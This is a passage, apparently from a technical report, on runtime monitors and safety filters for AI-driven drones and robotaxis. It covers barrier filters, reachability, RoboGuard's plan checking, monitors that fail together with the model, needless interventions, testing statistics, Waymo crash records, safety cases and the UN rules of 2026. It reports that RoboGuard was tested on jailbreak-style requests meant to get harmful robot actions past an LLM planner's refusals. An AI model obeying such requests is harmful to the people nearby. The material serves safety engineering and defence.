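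So far the calculation assumes that the drone can change speed instantly. To follow the limit $v = \alpha d$ exactly, it has to decelerate at $\alpha v$. At 12 metres a second that is 6 m/s², more than the 4 it can manage, so a rate of 0.5 works only up to 8 metres a second. The engineer could lower the rate to a third, in which case the filter would start slowing the drone 36 metres from the fence, twice its braking distance. A better option is to subtract the braking distance from the margin:

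$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

This margin is zero at the last point where full braking still works. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) studies the same difficulty among several obstacles, where a real drone may be unable to meet conditions that a drone with unlimited acceleration could.

Choosing the closest safe command can also leave the vehicle stuck. If a tower stands between the drone and its destination, the model may keep telling it to fly forward while the filter holds it at the tower's edge until the battery runs low. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps the barrier as a strict limit and adds a preference for safe commands that lead around the obstacle and back to the route.

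Corrections can also affect the model's later output. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) warns that a filter may push a VLA into situations that its training demonstrations did not include. A robotaxi trained only on driving in the middle of its lane may propose worse paths once a filter has moved it to the edge, and those paths may also need correcting. The paper's remedy is to collect more varied demonstrations, so that the model has examples of how to continue from such positions.

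### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates the safe set directly. This is the set of states from which some sequence of commands keeps the vehicle within its limits, even if the wind or another driver does the worst that the engineer's assumptions allow. The calculation gives each state the same kind of value that ShieldVLA's critic learned to estimate during training.

The exact calculation quickly becomes too large. A drone's position and velocity take six numbers, and a grid with 100 values for each has $100^6$, or a trillion, points. Many systems therefore calculate only what they need during the flight. Before passing on the model's next command, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from the state the command would lead to. It accepts the command if the simulated drone stays outside the fence and comes to a hover. Otherwise it starts the backup immediately, while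 the manoeuvre still works. Hobbs and colleagues note that an aeroplane, which can't stop in the air, can end the manoeuvre by flying in a safe circle. They caution that small errors in the simulation matter more the longer it runs.

A neural network can estimate the safe set much faster, and from sensor data instead of a finished map. The filter in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) runs 200 times a second, so a drone flying at 12 metres a second moves 6 centimetres between checks. It would move 60 centimetres with one of the paper's comparison planners, which runs 20 times a second. The filter's success rates matched or exceeded those of the planners and geometric barriers in the comparison. However, the margin briefly became negative in a hardware test, and only the extra clearance around the robot prevented a collision. A learned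 estimate also lacks the proof that a verified monitor is supposed to provide.

### Checking a language model's plan

Distances and speeds are enough to define a fence, but a mission plan can also break rules about order and context. Temporal logic can express such rules, and *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) was an early proposal for enforcing them on robots that language models control. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which also works out what general rules mean in the robot's current surroundings.

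The safeguard has two stages. In the first, a separate language model receives the general rules, such as not harming anyone, and a map of the places and objects the robot has found so far. It never receives the user's instructions, so nobody can use them to make it drop a rule. It reasons through the rules one by one and translates each into a formula about particular actions, for example that the robot must never go to region 4, where a person is standing. In the second stage, ordinary software runs the proposed plan through an automaton, which is built from the formulas and changes state with each step of the plan. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan. If not, the software substitutes behaviour that satisfies the formulas.

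Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit, that were worded to get past the planner's own refusals. In simulation, the robot carried out 92.3% of these requests without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. On a real wheeled robot, the figures were 100% and 0%. RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks.

RoboGuard's second stage provably enforces every formula it receives, so the remaining failures came from wrong or missing formulas. Some tests, for instance, required the first stage to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of simulated tests, removing the language model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard also depends on the map, because it generates no rule about a person until the robot has detected one.

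The delivery drone's closed airspace and height limit need no such translation, but RoboGuard's first stage could help with a rule such as "avoid crowds" if the map shows a market in the square on today's route. This stage has to query a large model, so it is too slow to react to a gust, but it could easily check a plan before departure.

### Filters on learned representations

A map with labelled regions still omits much of what a camera shows. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose applying safety filters to the internal representations of generative models, which may encode dangers that no engineer listed. Their example is a chatbot that helps a child heat up food. Telling the child to take a bowl is harmless at first, but becomes dangerous if the bowl is metal and the child then puts it in the microwave. A robotaxi's filter could similarly learn that smoke over the road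 ahead tends to lead to trouble. The filter would need examples of such trouble, and its assurance would be only as good as the representation it used.

The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses some of the attention weights of the VLA it protects. These weights determine how much each region of the image influences the model's output, and they help the filter distinguish the object the robot should touch from those it should avoid. Using them adds little computation because the model calculates them anyway. But if the attention falls on the wrong object, the model and its filter may both be wrong at the same time.

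### When the model and the monitor fail together

Supporters of runtime assurance sometimes argue that a verified monitor makes the model's errors harmless. Suppose the model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the rate of uncaught errors is

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}.$$

Now suppose that a tenth of the model's errors come from a sensor fault that also blinds the monitor. If $c$ is this shared fraction and $q$ the monitor's miss rate for all other errors, the rate becomes

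$$10^{-4}\,\big[\,c + (1-c)\,q\,\big] = 10^{-4}\,(0.1 + 0.0009) \approx 10^{-5} \text{ per hour},$$

which is about 100 times higher. For 1,000 drones that each fly 2,000 hours a year, it means about 20 uncaught errors a year instead of one every five years. A monitor that misses ten times fewer of the other errors would improve the total by less than 1%. To bring the shared failures alone down to $10^{-7}$, the engineers would have to reduce the shared fraction from a tenth to a thousandth.

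These inputs are invented, but it is easy to find faults that affect both the controller and its monitor. If satellite signals bounce off the hospital building and shift the drone's position estimate by 40 metres, both the autopilot and the monitor will place the drone outside the closed airspace. The 2 metres that the engineer allowed for position error is too little to prevent this. On the robotaxi, low sun can hide a pedestrian from both the VLA and a monitor that uses the same camera.

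The monitor therefore needs its own sensors, preferably of another type, such as lidar to check a model that relies on cameras. ASTM's input manager also has to compare readings with each other and with what is physically possible. For example, if the satellite position jumps 40 metres while the motion sensors show steady flight, the input manager should reject the new position.

A system that detects a fault also needs a safe way to respond. Auto GCAS will not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed, because a wrong attitude reading could make it roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. This is sensible when a pilot is on board, but a delivery drone has nobody to take over, so a sensor fault should trigger a fallback that works without that sensor. For example, a drone that has lost its satellite position may drift if it tries to hover.

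### Hazards outside the monitor's model

Even an independent monitor that works perfectly enforces only the constraints it represents. A geometric monitor checks distances, speeds and boundaries, so it would let the robotaxi drive past Waymo's burning vehicle, or into floodwater that the lidar registers as a flat road. It would not stop the robotaxi for a police officer's raised hand if the officer were standing on the pavement. On the drone, it would allow a delivery to the wrong garden.

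Developers add a vision-language-action (VLA) model partly because it might handle situations that conventional software cannot describe. The monitor protects the vehicle less well in these situations than in ones that conventional software could already describe, so training and testing have to cover them. The integrator can extend the monitor with a smoke detector or a water sensor, but each addition needs verification, and a monitor with enough of them would no longer be simple.

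### Needless interventions

A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. Suppose the robotaxi's monitor checks ten trajectories a second and wrongly rejects one in 100,000. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it would brake without reason about every three hours. If the model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, the monitor would make about 3,600 needless interventions for each justified one. Requiring several rejections in a row before braking would prevent many of the needless interventions, but each additional check delays the response to a real danger.

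The developers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out when a recovery would feel justified, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. From these dives, they determined that a recovery isn't a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground.

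In traffic, much of the excess caution comes from assumptions about other people. A monitor that allows for any movement a driver could physically make has to guard against every oncoming car swerving, so the robotaxi would hardly move. Bajcsy and Fisac hope that models trained on human behaviour could narrow these assumptions. This would make the car more useful, but its safety guarantee would depend on a learned prediction.

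### Fallbacks that create danger

Hobbs and colleagues give a vehicle at rest in a safe location as an example of a state that stays safe indefinitely. The location matters because other cars can hit a vehicle that has stopped on a motorway. Suppose the robotaxi stops in its lane beyond a bend, and the next driver, travelling at 120 kilometres an hour, first sees it from 100 metres away. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver covers 50 metres before braking. If the driver then brakes at 6 m/s² over the remaining 50 metres, the car still hits the robotaxi at about 80 kilometres an hour.

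Reaching the hard shoulder would be much safer, but the backup would have to detect traffic behind it and change lanes, which makes it harder to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to use a more capable backup without proving it safe in advance. The system checks each of the backup's plans while the vehicle is moving and keeps the last one that passed. If a new plan fails the check, the vehicle carries out the stored one. In one case study, this method provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The proof relies on assumptions about how the other aircraft behave, and a motorway monitor would need similar assumptions about drivers outside the system.

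The right fallback for a drone depends on what is below it. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone project at the German Aerospace Center in which the monitor ends the flight if the aircraft violates its geofence. This is reasonable because the drone flies over unpopulated land, but over a town, ending the flight could drop the aircraft on somebody.

ASTM allows several backups, ranked by priority. The delivery drone could hover while it has enough battery, then fly to a landing place from a stored list, and open a parachute only if its motors fail. The operator would have to keep that list up to date, because a car park that is empty at night may be full by noon.

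### Evidence from hardware

Much of the experimental work from 2025 and 2026 used simulators, laboratory arms or small ground robots. It provides useful evidence that the filters work, but little evidence of how often they would interrupt a delivery round or a taxi service. In tests on the real robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful requests and the robot completed all ten safe tasks. By the same calculation as for the earlier route-planning tests, these results are compatible with RoboGuard missing up to 10% of harmful requests and spoiling up to 31% of safe tasks. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) reports that a real robot arm moved around a fragile bottle and finished its task once a barrier filter corrected its planned movements, but this is a single case study.

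Waymo's record covers far more driving, but it measures the model and the checking layer together. It can't show how many dangerous trajectories the layer blocked, or how many passengers had a needless stop.

An integrator should record how enforcement affects safety and how much it hinders the mission. *Your Model Already Knows* counts the runs that finish the task without a collision, so a robot that avoids obstacles by standing still gets no credit. Hobbs and colleagues suggest also measuring how long the backup is in control and how much it changes the commands. A low intervention rate can mean either that the model rarely errs or that the monitor misses its errors. To find out which, the integrator can replay recorded trips with more accurate position data and check whether the vehicle crossed a boundary without triggering the monitor.

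## Testing the system and making the safety case

An integrator who has trained the model and added a monitor still has to show that the whole vehicle is safe enough to release. The evidence usually comes in four stages: simulation, a closed track or test field, public roads or airspace with a person ready to take over, and finally service without supervision. The later stages are more realistic, but each hour of testing costs more and a mistake can hurt somebody.

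### Simulation

The cheapest test is open-loop. The tester plays a recorded drive to the model and compares each proposed trajectory with the path the human driver took. A common measure is the average distance between the two,

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\hat p_t - p_t\|,$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the position the model proposed for moment $t$ and $p_t$ is where the driver actually was. If the driver passed a crate on the left, a model that passes it safely on the right may be 3 metres off on average. A model that follows the driver's path half a metre too close to the crate and clips it is only 0.5 metres off, so it gets the better score. An open-loop test also hides compounding errors, because every new frame puts the car back where the human driver was. It is still a quick way to find out whether a new version of the model behaves differently from the old one.

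In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out the model's action, moves the other road users and generates the next sensor readings, so an early mistake affects everything that follows. For the drone, the integrator can connect the real autopilot to a computer that simulates only the air, the drone's motion and its sensors. This setup tests whether the autopilot accepts the language model's plan and flies it correctly, which common drone benchmarks don't test.

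Closed-loop tests can also estimate a crash rate. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates continuous traffic around the car instead of replaying a list of scenarios. In about 6,000 episodes, the open-source driving system Autoware Universe crashed about once every 240 miles ($4.16 \times 10^{-3}$ crashes per mile). The paper puts the average human driver's crash rate about 2,000 times lower. Perception errors didn't cause the crashes, because the simulator gave the planner the true positions of surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights. Unrealistic behaviour by the simulated drivers may have caused some of the crashes.

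### Simulators that are generative models

A simulator for testing a VLA must supply camera images as well as positions. Older simulators render the images from three-dimensional models hand-built by artists. Newer simulators are often generative models themselves, like the learned video model that SafeDojo uses for training. With these, a tester can request the same street in fog, or with a burning vehicle on it, without anyone modeling the flames.

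Such a simulator is likely to be least accurate in the situations where testing matters most. Its training data consists mainly of competent driving, with few examples of what the cameras show after a car mounts the pavement. If the tested model does something that unusual, the simulator has to extrapolate from little data. It can also drop objects from a scene, for example when a pedestrian walks behind a bus and never comes out on the other side. If the developer trained the simulator and the driving model on the same recordings, both may lack examples of floodwater, so the simulator won't generate the flood that would expose this gap in the driving model's training.

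To check a simulator's credibility, the integrator runs the same manoeuvres on a track and in the simulator and compares the results, starting with individual elements such as braking distance and sensor readings. Suppose the VLA detects a dummy pedestrian in 99% of the simulated runs but only 95% of the track runs. Its miss rate on the track is then five times the simulated rate, and the integrator has to either correct the simulator or stop using it to support claims about pedestrians. The comparison covers only the conditions tested on the track, so a good match in dry daylight is little evidence that the simulator is accurate for snow.

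Testers also need to check the simulated traffic itself. They can replace the driving system with a model of a human driver and compare the model's crash rate with that of real drivers. If the model crashes a hundred times as often, the driving system's simulated crash rate is probably too high as well.

### Track tests and supervised driving

A track has real brakes, sensors and weather, and the integrator can stage dangerous situations there with dummies, but the results still need careful reading. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) evaluated Autoware Universe on basic driving skills, in simulation and on a track. In one test it had to follow a car that set off, cruised and then made an emergency stop. It never collided in 120 runs and always stopped at least 7.4 metres behind. However, its median time headway at the closest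 point while cruising was 8.5 seconds, meaning it would need that long to cover the gap to the car in front. At 50 kilometres an hour, that gap would be 118 metres. The evaluation's upper limit for normal driving is 2.2 seconds. Autoware passed, but on a busy street other drivers would constantly move into such a gap, which the test did not include.

During tests on public roads, a safety driver takes over when the car is about to do something dangerous. This protects people, but it also means nobody knows whether the car would have braked half a second later. Testers therefore simulate the seconds after each takeover to estimate how many would have ended in a crash. The number of takeovers alone is a poor measure of safety, since it also depends on how nervous the driver is and what the company has told drivers to tolerate. Supervision also doesn't always prevent crashes. In 2018, an Uber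 test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian.

The drone's integrator can begin testing over an empty field with a pilot watching. There the team can deliberately offset the drone's satellite position reading, cut a motor or close an area to it mid-flight, none of which would be acceptable over a town.

### How many miles are enough

After a long drive without a crash, the true crash rate could still be well above zero. If crashes occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

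$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show that a car causes at most one death per 100 million miles, a company would need to test it over about 300 million miles without a death. The death rate with human drivers in the United States has been around 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

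*Driving to Safety*, by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (RAND Corporation, 2016), calculates that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. If the human rate is rounded to 1 death per 100 million miles, the requirement is 300 million miles. One death during testing raises it to 474 million, because the upper bound on the fatality rate after $n$ miles rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

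Small improvements are even harder to prove. At a rate of one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would kill 100 people on average in 10 billion miles. A fleet that is 20% safer would kill 80, but chance alone typically moves such a count by about nine in either direction.

Testing how often an event occurs takes far fewer miles when the event is more frequent. The table applies the same calculation to deaths, based on the round figure above, and to two kinds of crash, based on the human rates that Waymo uses for comparison.

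| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 300 million |
| Crash with a serious injury | 21 | 14 million |
| Crash with any injury | 377 | 0.8 million |

A company can show quite soon that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but it has to assume that deaths fall along with injuries. That assumption is plausible but not certain, because a car could avoid nearly all ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that makes it drive into floodwater at speed.

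The drone's safety is most naturally measured per flight. An operator who wants to show that at most one delivery in a million injures somebody needs three million deliveries without an injury, which would take 41 years at 200 a day. Operators who flew the same system could pool their records, but a drone company will still have to rely mostly on tests of its components and proofs about the monitor.

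Whatever unit is used to measure testing, the test conditions also have to resemble the conditions the vehicle will face. A record from dry suburbs can't establish a crash rate for icy hills, no matter how long it is.

### What happens to the evidence after an update

The calculation assumes that the same system drove all the miles. Retraining the model produces a different system, which may do worse in situations the old one handled well, because retraining can erase some of what the model learned earlier. On the strictest view, the developer must then start counting miles again from zero.

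No company could realistically drive 300 million miles on unchanged software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million driverless miles at the end of 2025, and Waymo reports 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. At that rate, about 17 million miles a month, 300 million would take around 18 months. The National Law Review's *New Study Finds Waymo Vehicles Crash Far Less Than Human Drivers* reports that Waymo recalled its vehicles in both May and June of 2026, so its software is unlikely to stay the same for that long.

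The type of update determines how much of the old evidence still applies. Most of it still applies after a map update. New weights could affect any behaviour, though the proof for the monitor still holds if the monitor is unchanged. The integrator can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and investigate every scene in which they differ, repeat all the simulated and track tests, and then release the update to a few cars before the rest.

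Even so, the operator of a large fleet could take weeks to notice that an update had made its vehicles more dangerous. Waymo's cars have about 0.01 crashes with serious injuries per million miles, or about 0.17 a month across the fleet. If an update made this rate ten times worse, the expected number in the next month would be 1.7, and about half the time there would be no more than one. Crashes with any injury occur at 0.67 per million miles, or about 11 a month. If an update doubled them to 23, Waymo would probably notice within the month, but about a dozen extra injury crashes would have happened by then.

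### Crash records of driverless fleets

Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage for researchers to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. The latest comparison in a peer-reviewed journal, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles. Its main results, as reported in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, include 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, analyzed insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports 90% fewer injury claims even when Waymo is compared with owners of the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance.

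*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison of robotaxis and human drivers, published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. Robotaxi operators had to report almost any contact to the federal government, while human drivers in the United States don't report over half of their crashes to the police. To make the figures comparable, the researchers read the description of every robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found that this was true of only 22% of the 736 crashes, even counting the doubtful ones. That 22% included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles.

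| Comparison | Waymo miles | Result against human drivers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries | Peer-reviewed, by Waymo |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | 92% fewer injury claims, 88% fewer property claims | Waymo describes it as in peer review |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes (95% interval 60–75%) | Preprint, independent |
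| Waymo | 271.3 million | 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 82% fewer with any injury | Company website |

Waymo's figure for serious injuries corresponds to about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With a count of three, the underlying average could be as high as 8.8, but even then the reduction would be about 85%. The result of Teoh and colleagues is also fairly robust. Waymo drives a larger share of its miles in Phoenix and San Francisco than people do, but weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there still gives a reduction of about 67%.

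The reduction in injury crashes depends a lot on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which raises the police figures by a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of area, because Waymo gives more weight to the dense parts of the city where its cars drive most. That weighting is reasonable, but it has a large effect. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while the figures from Teoh and colleagues imply 76% fewer.

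Empty cars also complicate injury comparisons. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so fewer people could be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures somebody. It doesn't explain why driverless cars have fewer crashes.

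The operators also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to identify the striking vehicle from these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points indicated that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such in only seven. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of text.

Some of the detailed results are weak. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they hit human-driven ones, which would ease the worry that robotaxis brake too abruptly. But the interval for the ratio is 0.35 to 1.03, which includes no difference. For crashes with cyclists, the ratio is 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. No driverless Waymo car had a fatal crash in those 50 million miles, but only 1.1 would be expected at the human rate in the same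 data. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would therefore have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

These averages cover only the places where the cars have driven. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo says that its benchmark excludes freeways and that its cities get little or no snow.

A controller with mission constraints can have a low crash rate and still violate those constraints repeatedly. The National Law Review lists 19 times Waymo cars passed school buses in Austin, at least 13 cars that drove into closed construction zones on freeways, and an empty car that floodwater swept away. Passing a stopped school bus rarely causes a crash, so even a car that did it every time could have an excellent crash record. The integrator therefore has to count such violations separately from crashes.

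These records are only indirect evidence about generative controllers, because they measure Waymo's models and its checking layer together. Waymo also divides its published mileage by location rather than by software version, so outsiders cannot tell how many miles a generative model influenced. None of the comparisons covers a VLA-driven fleet.

### Leading indicators

Because serious crashes are so rare, engineers look for leading indicators, which are events or measurements that change before the crash rate does. A near miss is the obvious example. One of the best-known measures is time to collision, the gap to the car in front divided by the speed at which it is shrinking:

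$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{rear}} - v_{\text{front}}}.$$

*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) points out that time to collision ignores acceleration. Suppose two cars are 10 metres apart and both are travelling at 20 metres a second, but the rear car is accelerating at 2 m/s². The calculated time to collision is infinite because their speeds are equal at this moment, but the cars will collide in just over three seconds.

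Headway is another simple indicator. Engineers can test an indicator by picking one crash and one stretch of normal driving at random and checking whether it rates the crash as riskier. Guessing would be right half the time. If headway were right 88% of the time, it would have what statisticians call an AUC of 0.88.

That would be a strong result for such a simple measurement, but headway would still give too many false alarms to warn of individual crashes. A threshold might catch 80% of crashes and also flag 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, the company would get 25,000 false alarms for every crash it caught. Headway is more useful for comparing software versions. If an update makes the fleet follow more closely, the company will see the change in millions of measurements within a day or so.

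An indicator also has to mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. Autoware Universe kept headways of at least 5.5 seconds in the car-following test, far longer than most people do, yet in *TeraSim* it crashed about 2,000 times as often as human drivers. A short headway suggests a human driver is impatient or inattentive, but a learned driving system can keep a safe distance and still turn across the path of a lorry. Traffic Technology Today likewise warns that some indicators may apply differently to automated systems. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* recommends collecting the same measurements from human drivers under comparable conditions, so that the company at least has a baseline.

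Converting near misses into a crash rate takes a further step, which *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes. Extreme value theory fits a curve to the worst near misses and extends it to the point of collision. For example, let each hour's worst near miss have a typical time to collision of $m$ seconds, with a spread of $s$. In the simplest version, the probability of a crash in an hour is

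$$P = 1 - \exp\!\left(-e^{-m/s}\right).$$

If $m$ is 3 seconds, the result is about 6 in a million when $s$ is 0.25 and 45 in a million when $s$ is 0.30. A small error in the fitted spread changes the estimate sevenfold, so the method is better at detecting a trend than at proving that a car meets an absolute limit.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

No single test can establish whether the robotaxi is safe, so the integrator has to combine the results of several tests in a safety case. A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the robotaxi gives way to people on crossings". The evidence might be 2,000 simulated crossings without a failure. In the argument, the integrator has to show that the simulated pedestrians are realistic enough, that the 2,000 crossings represent the city, and that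 the tested version is the one in the cars. Critics can accept all of the evidence and still reject the claim because one part of this argument is weak.

Several standards describe what such a case for a learned driver should cover:

- **ISO 21448** deals with harm that occurs although nothing is broken, for example when a camera works as designed but low sun hides a pedestrian. Developers look for conditions that trigger such failures, including ones they did not know about, and reduce the remaining risk. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor.
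- **ISO/PAS 8800**, from 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including how to choose training data, how to test a learned component and how to argue that it is safe.
- **UL 4600** applies to autonomous products that work without human supervision. It requires a safety case and provides long lists of topics that the case has to address. It also requires indicators that show, after release, whether the claims still hold.

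Most VLA errors fall under ISO 21448, because the network computes exactly what its weights specify and the output is still dangerous. None of these standards sets a number of miles or a crash rate that is safe enough for every vehicle, so the developer has to propose a threshold and defend it.

Waymo similarly separates the two uses of evidence. It uses its safety framework and safety case to decide whether each software release is ready, then uses the crash comparisons to check whether that process works. Teoh and colleagues agree that crashing less often than human drivers is not enough to make a fleet safe.

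### RAISE, a safety case for instructions

The safety-case method that Yu and colleagues developed for VLA driving is called RAISE. It adds passengers' instructions to the hazards that methods for older driving systems cover. For SimLingo, they started from five functions that the system has to perform:

- Process the camera's information properly.
- Reach the specified destination.
- Comment on the current driving scenario.
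- Align the action space, so that language and driving actions match.
- Reject dangerous instructions.

They then combined the ways these functions can fail with nine driving situations: being at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, keeping a constant speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing. "Go faster" may be harmless on an empty road and dangerous at an intersection, so the analysis has to label an instruction as safe or dangerous for each situation. They also recorded the outcomes of harmless instructions, which they call "safe events", whereas ordinary hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong.

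The results go into the two reusable patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. Both divide the argument by situation and contain placeholders that an analyst fills in for a particular car. An algorithm then builds the safety case. It starts with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe, fills in the patterns, and splits each claim into smaller ones until the system's documents contain evidence for each of them.

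Having both patterns is useful because a car that refuses every instruction would satisfy the first and fail the second. However, the paper's reason for accepting safe instructions is partly that the car would otherwise collect too many penalty points in a simulator's scoring. A real robotaxi needs a better reason, such as that a passenger may feel ill and need to get out.

SimLingo's evidence also comes from a simulator. The top claim of its safety case is explicitly limited to the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the only type of sensor and with other vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. Real pedestrians, however, look at the car, wave it through or step out because they expect it to stop. The case therefore supports at most the claim that SimLingo handles instructions safely in CARLA. To use the case for a real car, an integrator would have to add a claim that CARLA predicts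 behaviour on the road and support it with track tests.

Yu and colleagues present RAISE as an initial approach. They plan to add patterns for ambiguous or hostile wording, contradictory perception and uncertainty. Their analysis assumes that SimLingo is in its "action mode", so a safety case for a robotaxi would also need to claim that no passenger can switch modes.

### One branch for the robotaxi

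Suppose the integrator claims that "a passenger's request never makes the robotaxi reverse into a person" and supports this with three smaller claims. The integrator has the following evidence, with no failures in any test. The last column applies the $3/n$ rule to the number of runs.

| Claim | Evidence | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The VLA detects anyone standing behind the car | 100 track runs with dummies | 3% |
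| The VLA rejects the request when it has detected someone | 2,000 simulated requests | 0.15% |
| If the VLA reverses anyway, a monitor with its own lidar stops the car | 100 track runs with dummies | 3% |

Fifty more track runs for the first claim would lower the VLA's combined failure rate of 3.15% by one percentage point. The integrator may prefer to add simulated requests for the second claim because they cost almost nothing, but doubling them would lower the combined rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

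The argument then multiplies the failure rates of the VLA and the monitor:

$$0.0315 \times 0.03 \approx 0.001.$$

This is one collision for every 1,000 requests made with a person behind the car, but it assumes that the two failures are independent. A small child crouching at the bumper may be below both the camera's view and the lidar's lowest beam. If a tenth of the VLA's failures are of this kind, the rate is

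$$0.0315 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.03) \approx 0.004,$$

or four times as high. The assumption of independence is the weakest link, and none of the evidence in the table addresses it, because all the dummies were standing.

The integrator can remove the assumption by testing the complete car. The team would place small, crouching and partly hidden dummies behind it, cover the sensors with road dirt and count only the runs in which both the VLA and the monitor failed. After 1,000 runs without a joint failure, the joint failure rate is at most 0.3%. If passengers across the fleet ask a car to reverse 100 times a year while somebody is standing behind it, this rate still allows about one collision every three years. It may be better to stop accepting passenger requests to reverse, so that the safety case no longer needs this branch.

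## Getting a learned driver approved for the road

After finishing the safety case, an integrator must still meet the law wherever the robotaxi will carry passengers. In Europe and much of Asia, an authority examines a vehicle and grants type approval before anyone may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal government steps in later if one proves unsafe. Lawmakers designed both systems for human drivers. Both include detailed tests for brakes and lamps but none for driving, because a separate office examined the driver.

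### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, voted for the first worldwide rules on automated driving systems. It passed two versions with matching technical requirements, because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It will bind the countries that apply it, which will recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also covers the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, describes such a regulation as a non-binding template that each country may turn into law.

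The two versions have reached different stages. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, lists twelve parties that voted for the GTR, including China, the EU and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The GTR has been on the UN's global registry since the day of the vote.

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a wait of about one month, which does not fit this procedure. Until the regulation takes effect, no authority can grant an approval under it, and a country may still choose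 not to apply it from the first day.

### What the manufacturer has to do

Both versions give the manufacturer the same main duties:

1. Run a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks over the driving system's whole life, and let auditors examine it.
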